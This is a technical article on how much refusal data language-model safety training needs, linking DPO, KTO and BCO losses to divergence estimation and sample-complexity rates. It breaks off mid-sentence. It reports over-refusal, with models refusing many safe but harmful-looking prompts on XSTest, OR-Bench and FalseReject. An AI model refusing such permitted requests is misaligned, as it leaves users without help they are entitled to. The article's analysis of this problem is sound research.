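# How Much Refusal Data Is Enough, Judged by the Sample Complexity of Divergence Estimation

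## Refusal training, its two errors, and divergences between distributions

Refusal training teaches a language model to turn down harmful requests and answer safe ones. It comes after pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. That corpus contains dangerous material, which a freshly pretrained model will often reproduce on request. Developers correct this with refusal data, which consists of examples of prompts to refuse and prompts to answer.

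Suppose a team has 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 safe ones, each with a suitable response, and wants to know whether that is enough. In a fairly similar case, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three open models on 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers. The two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, then gave safe responses to 95% and 93% of harmful test prompts. But they answered only 66% and 79% of prompts in one test of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, and 34% and 59% in another. For these two models, 1,000 harmful examples were enough to make most responses to harmful prompts safe, but the trained models still failed to answer many safe prompts. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached only 72% safety on the same data, so how much data is enough also depends on the model.

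### How developers train refusal

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on prompts paired with written responses and raises the probability of each response, token by token. A written refusal usually has a stock statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and a rationale, such as that counterfeiting money is illegal and carries severe penalties. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) separates these two parts.

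Three other methods learn from bad responses as well as good ones.

- Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes two responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. It comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*.
- Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) drops the pairing and needs only a label on each response, desirable or undesirable. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, matched DPO's performance with it while using up to 90% fewer desirable examples.
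- Binary classifier optimization (BCO), from Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, trains the model as a classifier that sorts thumbs-up responses from thumbs-down ones.

All three score a response y to a prompt x by its implicit reward, β × ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen reference model (usually the same model before this stage), and β is a constant that sets how strongly training keeps π close to π_ref. With β at 0.1, a response that is ten times as likely under π as under π_ref has an implicit reward of about 0.23.

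The data the team has to collect depends on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning needs only one good response per prompt. DPO also needs an unwanted response, which is an answer if the prompt is harmful and a refusal if it is safe. These pairs, in which one response complies and the other refuses, are compliance-refusal data. In ordinary preference data, both responses may comply, with one better than the other.

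### The two errors and the tests for them

A trained model can err by complying with a harmful prompt or by refusing a safe one. Either error is easy to eliminate if the other is ignored, so a team has to measure both. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model that refuses everything is harmless but useless, while a model that answers everything never refuses a safe prompt.

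The usual quick test for the first error is AdvBench, a set of 520 short harmful instructions covering malware, fraud, weapons and disinformation. It is easy for aligned models, which refuse close to 100% of its plain prompts, according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026). A practitioner in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) described many of the prompts as only superficially different. *SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) is much broader, with about 21,000 harmful questions in 66 categories. Each category has at least 200 questions, so that a weak category can be seen even when the overall score is good. The benchmark also includes 5,000 questions reworded by known attack methods, chosen because they drew the most unsafe answers from the models tested.

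The second error occurs mostly on borderline prompts, which are safe but look harmful. It is measured by the false refusal rate, the share of safe prompts that the model refuses. XSTest has 250 safe prompts of ten types, including words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") and violent verbs with harmless objects. It also has 200 unsafe contrasts made by small edits, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". When Röttger and colleagues ran the set in 2023, Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%.

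XSTest soon became too easy for stronger models. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reported that Llama-3-70b could answer nearly all of it, and introduced a far larger, machine-generated set. One model wrote harmful prompts and rewrote each into five safe ones, and a majority vote of three other models removed those that were still harmful. This left 80,000 safe prompts, about 1,000 of which form a hard subset. The set also includes 600 harmful prompts to catch models that answer everything. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing the harmful prompts and refusing the hard safe ones was 0.89, so most of the models gained accuracy on one kind of prompt by losing it on the other. Newer models did somewhat better than their predecessors, but the problem persists on harder tests. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet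 complied with fewer than half of its safe test prompts.

The hard subset of OR-Bench contains only prompts that at least three large or recent models had refused, and FalseReject contains only prompts that at least one model had refused. False refusal rates on these sets are therefore good for comparing two models, or two versions of a training set, but a rate of 50% on either does not predict how often a model will refuse ordinary users.

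Measured compliance also depends on how responses are graded. Kim and Kim trained Llama-3.1-8B on 256 safety examples with standard refusals and 1,024 general ones. The model complied with 2% of AdvBench and with only 39% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with the 79% that Lu and colleagues report for the similar Llama-3-8B. Part of the gap may come from the training mixture, but the two percentages also measure slightly different things. Kim and Kim used a language model as judge and counted partial or overcautious answers as failures, whereas Lu and colleagues searched the responses for refusal phrases.

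### Divergences, with numbers

A divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero when they are identical. For refusal, the two distributions are the aligned distribution, D+, which pairs prompts with the wanted response, and the unaligned distribution, D−, which pairs the same prompts with the unwanted one. Real responses are too numerous to list, so this example uses a single harmful prompt and assumes that only three responses to it exist.

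| Response | Aligned (D+) | Unaligned (D−) | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 |
| Vague, partial answer | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Full instructions | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The last column is the density ratio, the probability of a response under D+ divided by its probability under D−. Most of the common divergences are averages of some function of this ratio. Statisticians call these f-divergences.

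The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio over responses drawn from D+. Here that gives 0.7 × ln 7 + 0.2 × ln 0.5 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 1.06. The order of the distributions matters, since inverting the ratio and averaging over D− gives about 0.89.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two columns, which here is (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.6. If someone flips a fair coin to choose one of the two distributions and draws a response from it, the best possible guesser can name the right distribution from the response with probability (1 + 0.6) / 2, or 80%.

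Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their even mixture, which here is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The KL divergence to the mixture is 0.20 from D+ and 0.23 from D−. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of the two, about 0.22.

Now let the unaligned distribution produce flat refusals less and less often, with the lost probability going to full instructions.

| Probability of a flat refusal under D− | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0 | Largest possible value |
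|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 1.06 | 4.27 | infinite | none |
| Total variation | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.69 (ln 2) |

KL becomes infinite because its first term now divides 0.7 by zero. A single response that D+ produces and D− never does is enough to cause this, however similar the distributions are elsewhere. The other two barely change in the last step, and both stay bounded even when the distributions share no responses.

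The literature also uses two other divergences from this family. Chi-squared is the average, over responses drawn from D−, of the squared difference between the density ratio and 1. It is 4.02 in the first example and, like KL, can be infinite. Squared Hellinger distance is the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. It is 0.46 in the same example and cannot exceed 2. Scales vary between papers, so their figures may not be directly comparable. Total variation runs from 0 to 2 in *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (Sreekumar and Goldfeld, 2021), and the Jensen-Shannon function in *f-GRPO and Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) gives twice the usual value.

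### Estimating a quantity from a sample

In the example the probabilities were known. A team with a dataset has only samples, and must estimate.

The share of heads in n flips of a coin is an estimate of how often the coin lands heads, and it varies a little from one set of n flips to the next. The variance of the estimate measures this scatter, and its square root is the standard error, which for a fair coin is 0.5 / √n. The standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 flips and 0.5 percentage points with 10,000, so a hundred times as much data makes the estimate ten times as precise. When an error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, statisticians say it shrinks at the parametric rate.

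Bias is a different fault, because more data doesn't remove it. If a scorekeeper records one tail in ten as a head, the recorded share of heads for a fair coin will settle at 55%, and further flips will only make that wrong figure look more secure. The error floor is the error that remains however many more examples of the same kind are added. Refusal tests can be biased in this way too. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) reports that matching on refusal phrases undercounts the refusals of fine-tuned models, by an amount that depends on each model's style, so its experiments use a language model as grader. Cui and colleagues had found keyword matching within about 1 to 2.5 percentage points of GPT-4's grading on the two models they give figures for. Both findings can be true, since fine-tuning may change the wording of a refusal without changing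 the decision.

Sample complexity is the number of examples needed to reach a stated error with a stated confidence. For the fair coin, getting within 5 points with 95% confidence takes about 385 flips, and getting within 1 point takes about 9,600. The same arithmetic applies to test sets. A false refusal rate of 40% measured on XSTest's 250 safe prompts has a standard error of about 3 points, so a difference of 2 points between two models on that test is weak evidence that they differ. The formula assumes that examples are independent. If many of AdvBench's 520 prompts are near-copies of one another, they provide less information than 520 independent prompts would.

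The second table suggests why the density ratio is harder to estimate than a coin's bias. If D− produces a flat refusal once in 1,000 responses, a sample of 1,000 has roughly a 37% chance of containing none. From a sample with no flat refusals, a team could not tell whether the true probability was 0.001, 0.0001 or zero, but the KL divergence for those three cases is 4.3, 5.9 and infinity.

### Where the two subjects meet

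A team can use coin-flip arithmetic to work out how many test prompts it needs, but not how many training examples. That would require knowing what quantity the training process estimates from those examples, and divergences might help here.

A variational estimator estimates the divergence between two distributions without writing down either one. It trains a function to tell their samples apart and estimates the divergence from how well the function succeeds. Sreekumar and Goldfeld study the case where the function is a neural network, and they split the error into a part due to the network's limited flexibility, which more data does not reduce, and a part due to the finite sample. DPO, KTO and BCO are similar. They take samples of good and bad responses and train a function, the implicit reward, to score the good ones higher. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*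 (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the resemblance is exact for several such losses. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025) presents a method designed to estimate a density ratio, and proves that the trained model converges to the true distribution of preferred responses as the data grow.

If a training loss estimates a divergence, the known sample complexity of divergence estimation is a candidate answer to the team's question. It may not be the right one, because the team wants two low error rates and a divergence is one number averaged over all prompts. If borderline prompts make up 1% of the data, a model could mishandle all of them and shift the total variation by at most 0.01, which most statisticians would consider a small error.

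## What a safety-training loss estimates

Variational estimators use a single formula, and Haldar and colleagues showed that the KTO and BCO losses are versions of it, with the implicit reward as the scoring function. The short derivation shows fairly precisely what the result covers.

### The variational formula

An f-divergence is the average of f(R) over responses drawn from D−, where R is the density ratio and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. KL uses f(t) = t ln t, and total variation uses f(t) = ½|t − 1|.

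A team with only samples doesn't know R, so it can't compute this average directly. The way around the problem uses the convex conjugate of f, written f*(u), which is the largest value that ut − f(t) takes over all t. It follows from this definition that, for every t and u,

f(t) ≥ ut − f*(u).

Now take any function T that gives each prompt-response pair a score. Put R in place of t and T in place of u, and average both sides over D−. The left side becomes the divergence. On the right, the average of R × T over D− equals the average of T over D+, because multiplying by R converts the probabilities of D− into those of D+. This gives

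D_f ≥ E_D+[T] − E_D−[f*(T)],

where E means an average over the distribution named beside it. The unknown ratio has dropped out of the right side, and what remains is two averages that a sample can approximate. The two sides are equal when T = f′(R), the slope of f at the density ratio. The divergence is therefore the largest value that the right side can reach:

D_f = sup over T of { E_D+[T] − E_D−[f*(T)] }.

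Total variation is the easiest case to check by hand. Its f*(u) is u, provided that the scores stay between −½ and ½, so the task is to make the average score under D+ exceed the average under D− by as much as possible. In the three-response example (0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 under D+, and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 under D−), the best scores are ½ for the flat refusal and −½ for the other two. The averages are then 0.2 and −0.4, and their difference, 0.6, is the total variation. Scoring the vague answer ½ as well reduces the difference to 0.4. Any scoring function that stays within the range gives a lower bound on the total variation.

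### From the formula to the training losses

In place of T, Haldar and colleagues put a function of the implicit reward r. Since f* may be finite only on a limited range, an increasing function g, called the link, first maps r into that range. The result is the f-divergence optimizer (FDO), a loss for any f-divergence:

L = −E_D+[g(r)] + E_D−[f*(g(r))].

The loss L is the right side of the variational formula with its sign reversed, so training raises the lower bound on D_f as it lowers L. If r could be any function, the minimum of L would equal −D_f.

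KTO has this form. With equal weights on the two labels, its loss is the average of 1 − σ(r − z) over desirable responses plus the average of σ(r − z) over undesirable ones, where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and z is a reference point. This sum equals 1 minus the difference between the average of σ under D+ and its average under D−. The largest possible value of that difference is the total variation distance, as in the earlier formula but with scores from 0 to 1 instead of −½ to ½, so the minimum loss is 1 − TV.

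BCO is logistic regression. Apart from an offset, it minimises the average of −ln σ(r) over good responses plus the average of −ln(1 − σ(r)) over bad ones. The best σ(r) is R / (1 + R), the probability that a response came from D+ if both sources were equally likely beforehand. Substituting this gives a minimum loss of ln 4 − 2 × JS, where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sources.

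Haldar and colleagues then designed a loss for KL, the KL-divergence optimizer (KLDO). It uses a variant of the variational formula, due to Donsker and Varadhan, in which KL is the largest value of E_D+[T] − ln E_D−[e^T]. With r in place of T, the loss is

L = −E_D+[r] + ln E_D−[e^r],

and its minimum is −KL. Adding the same constant to every score leaves this loss unchanged, which will matter below. The drawback is that the logarithm sits outside the average. A small batch gives a biased estimate of the log of an average, so the method keeps a moving average over past batches to reduce the bias in its gradients.

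DPO is harder to interpret this way because its loss depends on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Haldar and colleagues prove a bound on the minimum of this loss in terms of total variation, but give no closed form for the divergence it estimates. They find that this divergence follows an S-shaped curve that flattens when the two distributions are far apart. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) treats the same loss as ratio estimation, and *BSO* (2026) identifies it as the logistic regression case in a wider family of ratio estimators. On this reading, DPO learns to tell a correctly ordered pair from the same pair with its labels swapped. If the good and bad responses to each prompt are independent draws, the minimum loss is ln 2 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between ordered and swapped pairs.

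The table gives the minimum of each loss in three situations, assuming that r can be any function.

| Loss | Minimum | D+ and D− identical | Three-response example | No response in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 1 − TV | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| BCO | ln 4 − 2 × JS | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0 |
| DPO, independent pairs | ln 2 − JS of ordered and swapped pairs | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0 |
| KLDO | −KL | 0 | −1.06 | −∞ |

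The 2025 paper extends its claim to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a reward model on ranked pairs and then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's loss is the same as DPO's, except that r comes from a separate network. The table doesn't describe the second stage, which is a different optimisation.

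### What the optimal model does

The best T is f′(R), so the best implicit reward is the r for which g(r) = f′(R). Writing r out in terms of probabilities then gives the model itself:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × h(R(x, y)) / Z(x).

The function h isn't constant and never decreases as R rises, and Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. Haldar and colleagues call this property alignment consistency. Compared with the reference model, the optimal model shifts probability towards responses that are relatively more common under D+.

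How sharply it shifts depends on the divergence and on β. *f-GRPO and Beyond* lists the best reward for each divergence with its standard link. This reward is ln R for Jensen-Shannon, ln R plus a constant for KL, half of ln R for squared Hellinger, and 2(R − 1) for chi-squared. Total variation is the extreme case, because its best reward is as high as possible wherever R is above 1 and as low as possible wherever R is below 1. A response 1.1 times as likely under D+ therefore gets the same reward as one 1,000 times as likely.

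Alignment consistency concerns only the direction of the change and doesn't require the model to end up matching D+. When the best reward is ln R, h(R) is R to the power 1/β. If the reference model behaves like D− in the three-response example, the optimal model at β = 1 is exactly D+. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the optimal model multiplies the odds of a flat refusal against a vague answer by 14 to the tenth power, about 290 billion. It would then give flat refusals practically every time, although D+ gives them only 70% of the time. For refusal this may be harmless or even welcome, but if 70% of the wanted responses to some kind of prompt were refusals, the model would learn to refuse such prompts practically every time.

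Statisticians use "consistent" in a stronger sense, to mean that an estimate converges to the true quantity as data accumulate. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* aims for that, and proves that some preferences can't be recovered by any amount of training under DPO's usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model. This model gives every response a single strength, and the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference in their strengths. Haldar and colleagues don't rigorously establish even alignment consistency for DPO. Alignment consistency does hold for independent pairs, where the log odds of the correct order are ln R of one response minus ln R of the other, which is a Bradley-Terry model with ln R as the strength.

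### Unaligned responses and harmful prompts

Dividing the data into aligned and unaligned distributions is different from dividing it into safe and harmful prompts, as a table of compliance-refusal data shows. The "divergence between the aligned and unaligned distributions" is therefore not a distance between safe and harmful prompts.

| | Aligned (D+) | Unaligned (D−) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | Refusal | Compliance |
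| Safe prompt | Compliance | Refusal |

The divergence compares the two columns. Both kinds of prompt appear in each column in the same proportions, so you can't tell D+ from D− by the prompts alone. If the dataset has equal numbers of harmful and safe prompts, you can't tell them apart by the responses alone either, and have to look at which response goes with which prompt. Because the prompts are the same in both columns, the divergence is the average, over prompts, of the divergence between the wanted and unwanted responses to each one. It could be very large even if the model had learned the right response to every prompt separately, without learning what makes a prompt harmful in general.

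The separation theorem is about the probability that the optimal model implicitly gives to a prompt's correct safety label, harmful or safe. For an alignment-consistent method, this probability is above one half for every prompt, so choosing the label with probability above one half always gives the correct one. The theorem also shows that the probability is at least as high with compliance-refusal data as with ordinary preference data.

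Suppose an observer reads only the model's response and guesses whether the prompt was harmful, with harmful and safe prompts equally common. If compliance-refusal training leads the model to refuse 95% of harmful prompts and 5% of safe ones, the observer is right 95% of the time. In preference data, the better response to a harmful prompt may be a cautious answer and the worse one a reckless answer. A model trained on such pairs might refuse 60% of harmful prompts and 5% of safe ones, and the observer would then be right only about 78% of the time. When a model learns to refuse harmful prompts and comply with safe ones, its response reveals the label, so the model has to compute the label from the prompt.

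Haldar and colleagues use this to explain why the internal representations of harmful and safe prompts form separate clusters after safety training. They measure the separation with the Bhattacharyya distance, which is zero when two clusters coincide and grows as they overlap less. In *f-GRPO and Beyond*, the distance in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was 2.48 before training and between 5.8 and 17.3 after training with DPO, KTO, BCO or one of six FDO losses. As predicted, compliance-refusal data also produced more separation than preference data. The distance reached 9.19 with compliance-refusal data and 3.34 with preference data in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 5.75 and 4.53 in a Llama 3.2 model.

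The theorem is about probabilities, while these measurements are of distances between clusters. A model could get every label right while keeping the clusters close together, as long as its later layers could tell them apart. The Llama results also suggest that distance doesn't fully explain robustness. That model's overall robustness score was 95 with compliance-refusal data and 31 with preference data, a much larger change than the one in distance. The claim that separation must follow from training is therefore partly proved and partly measured. The theorem also covers only prompts that the two distributions contain, so it doesn't predict how the model will sort borderline prompts about medicines if they never occur in the data.

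### Unlimited data and a finite dataset

All these results describe the minimum of an average over the full distributions. In practice, a team minimises an average over, say, 1,000 examples, and the two minima can be very different.

Suppose someone assigned the good and bad labels by coin flip. D+ and D− would then be identical, and the true divergence would be zero. But long responses almost never repeat, so a large enough model could memorise the labels of all 1,000 and score every one correctly. BCO's training loss would then approach 0, which corresponds to the largest possible Jensen-Shannon divergence (last column of the first table). A low training loss is therefore not evidence that the model has learned the difference between D+ and D−. Fresh examples are more informative. Once training has fixed T, the difference between the variational formula's two averages on new data is an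 unbiased estimate of a lower bound on the divergence, at least for the general FDO form.

The theorems of Haldar and colleagues don't include sample size, and *f-GRPO and Beyond* notes that losses with the same guarantees may behave differently on finite samples. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* and *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) prove finite-sample bounds on the error of models trained with related losses. The bound in the second paper has one term for how closely the best available model can fit D+ and another that shrinks with the number of examples but grows with the flexibility of the model.

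Even these guarantees do not always cover the loss used in practice. Takahashi and colleagues point out that the original density ratio loss has exploding gradients, and that the transformation used to control them also removes the guarantee. Their own method is intended to control the gradients while keeping the guarantee. Neither bound applies to KTO, BCO or DPO.

### Probabilities that must sum to one

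The variational formula lets T be any function, but the implicit reward is constrained in a way that an ordinary classifier is not. A model's probabilities for each prompt must sum to one, so raising the probability of one response means lowering the probability of others.

Suppose a safe prompt has only two possible responses, an answer and a refusal. D+ answers 90% of the time, D− answers 10% of the time, the reference model answers 95% of the time, and β is 1. Without its offset, the BCO loss would reach its theoretical minimum of 0.65 if the answer had a reward of ln 9, about 2.2, and the refusal had a reward of −2.2. But the answer's probability can rise only from 0.95 to 1, which limits its reward to about 0.05. The lowest loss the model can reach is 1.00, when it cuts the probability of a refusal from 5% to about 0.5%. That change is useful, but estimating the Jensen-Shannon divergence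 from this loss would give 0.19, while the true value is 0.37.

An offset can help. BCO subtracts a running average of the rewards, and adding a constant to every reward leaves KLDO's loss unchanged, so only the difference between the two rewards has to be right. For this one prompt, an offset of −2.15 would make the ideal scores reachable. But a harmful prompt with the roles reversed, where D+ refuses 90% of the time and D− refuses 10%, needs an offset of +0.59 if the reference model again complies 95% of the time. No single offset works for both prompts, and refusal datasets always mix these two kinds.

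The general condition involves Z(x), the sum over responses y of π_ref(y|x) × exp(s(x, y)/β), where s is the ideal reward. Z(x) comes from the formula for the optimal model.

- If the loss uses the rewards as they stand, the model can reach the ideal only when Z(x) = 1 for every prompt.
- If the loss ignores one constant shared by the whole dataset, as KLDO does, Z(x) has to be the same for every prompt but needn't be 1.
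- If the loss uses only differences between responses to the same prompt, as DPO does, Z(x) cancels and the ideal is always within reach, given a flexible enough model.

When the condition fails, the minimised loss stays above −D_f, so its negative is a lower bound on the divergence. The formula for π* also no longer describes the exact minimum, because dividing by Z(x) changes the rewards.

The condition holds exactly, for example, if the reference model equals D−, β is 1, and the ideal reward is ln R. Z(x) is then the sum of the probabilities under D+, which is 1, provided that D− can produce every response that D+ can. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* covers a more realistic case, in which people label the reference model's own responses as good or bad. The reference model is then a mixture of D+ and D−, and the method expresses the density ratio so that the trained model matches the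 ratio exactly when the model equals D+.

This works only if the share of good responses is the same for every prompt. Takahashi and colleagues make the same assumption and describe it as an approximation. It looks like a poor approximation for refusal data, because a model without safety training complies with most requests, so most of its responses to safe prompts are good and most of its responses to harmful prompts are bad.

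DPO avoids the constraint, but because Z(x) cancels, nothing in the loss keeps the total probability of the two training responses from falling. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) illustrates this with a reference model that gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and a single training pair in which B beats A. One way to learn the preference is to move to 0.23, 0.47 and 0.30, which leaves C unchanged. Moving to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 gives the same DPO loss, although B has become less likely and the probability of C, which is not in the training pair, has more than doubled. If A is a full set of instructions, B a refusal and C a reworded set of instructions, the model could become more dangerous even as the loss improved.

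### When the two distributions barely overlap

For a harmful prompt in compliance-refusal data, D+ contains refusals and D− contains compliant answers, and almost no text is both. The density ratio is therefore very large for nearly every response in D+ and close to zero for nearly every response in D−. KL divergence is infinite or very large, total variation is close to 1, and Jensen-Shannon divergence is close to ln 2.

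*f-GRPO and Beyond* uses a separate term for the part of D+ that D− never produces. This term is the probability of that part under D+, multiplied by the limit of f(t)/t as t grows. The limit is infinite for KL and chi-squared, and finite for total variation, squared Hellinger and Jensen-Shannon. If D+ and D− do not overlap, the divergence depends only on the choice of f.

The value of the divergence then reveals very little about a refusal dataset, because it is known before any prompts are collected. Suppose one team collects 1,000 harmful prompts, each with a refusal as the good response and a compliant answer as the bad one, and no safe prompts. A second team adds 1,000 safe prompts, with compliant answers as the good responses and refusals as the bad ones. Total variation is about 1 for both datasets. In the first, a function that gives a high score to any response beginning with an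 apology separates D+ from D− perfectly, and the corresponding model refuses every request. In the second, that function is right only about half the time, so the model has to take the prompt into account. A dataset's usefulness depends on which function the model learns from it, and the divergence is the same whether that function is good or bad.

Lack of overlap also affects training. If the ideal reward is ln R and R is infinite, no finite reward reaches the minimum, and each further step of training can push the responses' rewards further apart. The final rewards then depend on β, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, as well as on the data. Takahashi and colleagues blame this problem for some of the instability of density ratio methods. To address it, they compare D+ with a mixture of D+ and D−. If D+ makes up a share α of the mixture, the ratio can't exceed 1/α,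 so an even mixture caps it at 2. In compliance-refusal data, however, the ratio would still be at its cap for almost every wanted response.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The theory doesn't cover supervised fine-tuning, the simplest way to train refusal. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the average of −ln π(y|x) over good responses, which is maximum likelihood. This loss equals the entropy of D+, which measures how varied the good responses are, plus the KL divergence from D+ to the trained model. It doesn't depend on D−, so in the three-response example its minimum is 0.80 whatever D− is.

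Supervised fine-tuning therefore reduces the divergence between the model and the good responses. It does not involve the divergence between good and bad responses, so a sample size derived from that divergence applies to supervised fine-tuning only by analogy. This matters in practice because the experiments by Lu and colleagues and by Kim and Kim, described earlier, both used supervised fine-tuning.

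Some of the reasoning about prompts still applies. A model that matched D+ would refuse harmful prompts and answer safe ones, so it would have to tell them apart, and the observer in the earlier example could infer the label from its responses just as well. This conclusion doesn't depend on a divergence between D+ and D−, only on the data containing enough prompts of both kinds for the model to learn the distinction.

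Some methods lie between the two approaches. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) raises the probability of refusals directly, including when the response has already begun with unsafe text, and adds a separate loss that lowers the probability of harmful responses. The refusal loss is still maximum likelihood, and the result for FDO doesn't automatically extend to the sum of the two losses.

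## Sample sizes implied by the convergence rates

A convergence rate describes how fast an estimator's error shrinks as the data grow. It usually has the form

error ≈ C × n^(−r),

where n is the number of examples, and neither C nor r depends on n. Solving for n gives

n = (C / error)^(1/r).

Suppose C is 1 and the target error is 0.1. Reaching it takes 100 examples at the parametric rate, where r is 1/2, and 10,000 at r = 1/4. If C is 10, the counts rise to 10,000 and 100 million. Theorems rarely give C in a usable form, so these absolute counts are unreliable. But C cancels in the ratio of two sample sizes for the same problem, so halving the error always multiplies n by 2^(1/r), which is 4 at the parametric rate and 16 at r = 1/4.

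### The divergence and the density ratio

A variational estimator produces an estimate of the divergence and the function used to score the samples. For most divergences, that function also gives an estimate of the density ratio. Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2008), in *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization*, derive convergence rates for the divergence and ratio estimates. They assume n samples from each of two distributions in d dimensions, and a density ratio with smoothness α, which is roughly the number of derivatives it has. When α is greater than d/2, the error in the KL divergence is of order n^(−1/2), while the error in the ratio, measured by Hellinger distance, is only of order n^(−α/(d + 2α)). No estimator can improve on either exponent for all ratios of that smoothness.

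The divergence is easier to estimate than the density ratio because it is the maximum of a formula, and small errors near a maximum barely change the formula's value. Nguyen and colleagues use the variational formula E_D+[ln g] − E_D−[g] + 1, whose maximum is the KL divergence and occurs when g equals the density ratio. In the three-response example from earlier, the KL divergence is 1.063 and the density ratio of a flat refusal is 7. If g is 20% too high for the flat refusal and correct for the other two responses, the formula gives 1.050, an error of about 1.2% in the divergence. If g is only 10% too high, the error is 0.3%.

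The error in the divergence generally has one part from sampling noise, of order n^(−1/2), and another of the order of the squared error in the ratio, n^(−2α/(d + 2α)). The second part shrinks faster than the first exactly when α > d/2, which gives the condition.

The optimal model described earlier multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a function of the ratio R, and the divergence doesn't appear in that formula. A team training a model therefore has to use the slower rate. It could rely on the faster rate if it only wanted to report how far apart its good and bad responses are.

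At the slower rate, halving the error multiplies the number of examples needed by 2^(2 + d/α), which is between 4 and 16 because d/α lies between 0 and 2. With d = 10 and α = 6, the rate's exponent is 6/22, or about 0.27, and the multiplier is about 12.7. Starting from 1,000 examples, halving the error in the ratio would take about 12,700 examples, while halving the error in the divergence would take only 4,000.

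The upper limit of 16 applies only if smoothness rises with dimension. *Local polynomial density ratio estimation* (Holzmann and Meister, 2026) proves a rate of the same form without this condition. If α stays at 2, that rate implies a multiplier of 128 in 10 dimensions and about 4.5 quadrillion in 100.

More encouragingly, their result requires only the ratio to be smooth. The two densities can be so irregular that no estimator could recover either one. If this carries over to text, a model could learn which responses are relatively more common under D+ from far less data than it would need to learn the whole distribution of responses.

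A model may not need the exact ratio either. If the true ratio of a refusal is 7 and the estimate is 5, training still pushes the model towards refusing. Holzmann and Meister show that sampling noise becomes exponentially less likely to move the estimate at a given point by more than a fixed amount as the number of examples near that point grows. Where the ratio is far from 1, the model might therefore learn the right decision from far fewer examples than the general rate suggests. But nearby examples are scarce in high dimensions. A neighbourhood half as wide as a unit cube covers half of the cube in one dimension and about a thousandth in ten. Unusual borderline prompts have few neighbours, so they would probably be among the last to improve.

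### Approximation error and estimation error

Nguyen and colleagues assume that the true ratio is among the functions their estimator can choose. A neural network of fixed size generally can't represent it exactly, and Sreekumar and Goldfeld account for the gap. They study a network with one hidden layer of k neurons. A small k raises the approximation error, the part that more data doesn't reduce. A large k gives the network more freedom to fit accidents of the sample, which raises the estimation error. Up to a constant, their bound on the average error in the KL divergence is

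d^(1/2) k^(−1/2) + d^(3/2) (log k)^7 n^(−1/2).

The first term is the approximation error and the second is the estimation error. If k grows in proportion to n, the sum shrinks at the parametric rate, apart from the logarithm. Chi-squared and squared Hellinger distance have similar bounds.

| Divergence | Approximation error | Estimation error | Log factor in the estimation error at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
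| KL | d^(1/2) k^(−1/2) | d^(3/2) (log k)^7 n^(−1/2) | about 750,000 |
| Chi-squared | d k^(−1/2) | d^(3/2) (log k)^2 n^(−1/2) | about 48 |
| Squared Hellinger | d^(1/2) k^(−1/2) log k | d^(3/2) (log k)^3 n^(−1/2) | about 330 |

A logarithm raised to the seventh power can be large, even though statisticians usually ignore logarithms because they grow slowly. Taken literally, a factor of 750,000 in the error would multiply the required number of examples by the square of that factor, which is more than 500 billion.

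The logarithmic factor arises because the required size of the network's weights is unknown, so the proof lets the weights grow with the number of neurons k, in proportion to log log k for KL. If the designer knows in advance a number M that bounds both the divergence and the roughness of the log ratio, the logarithm disappears and the constant depends on M instead. If M is unknown, the approximation guarantee for KL applies only once log log k reaches M. For M = 3, that takes about 530 million neurons. Below that size, the bound holds only because its constant is large enough to cover the whole divergence.

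Total variation behaves differently. Its bound is

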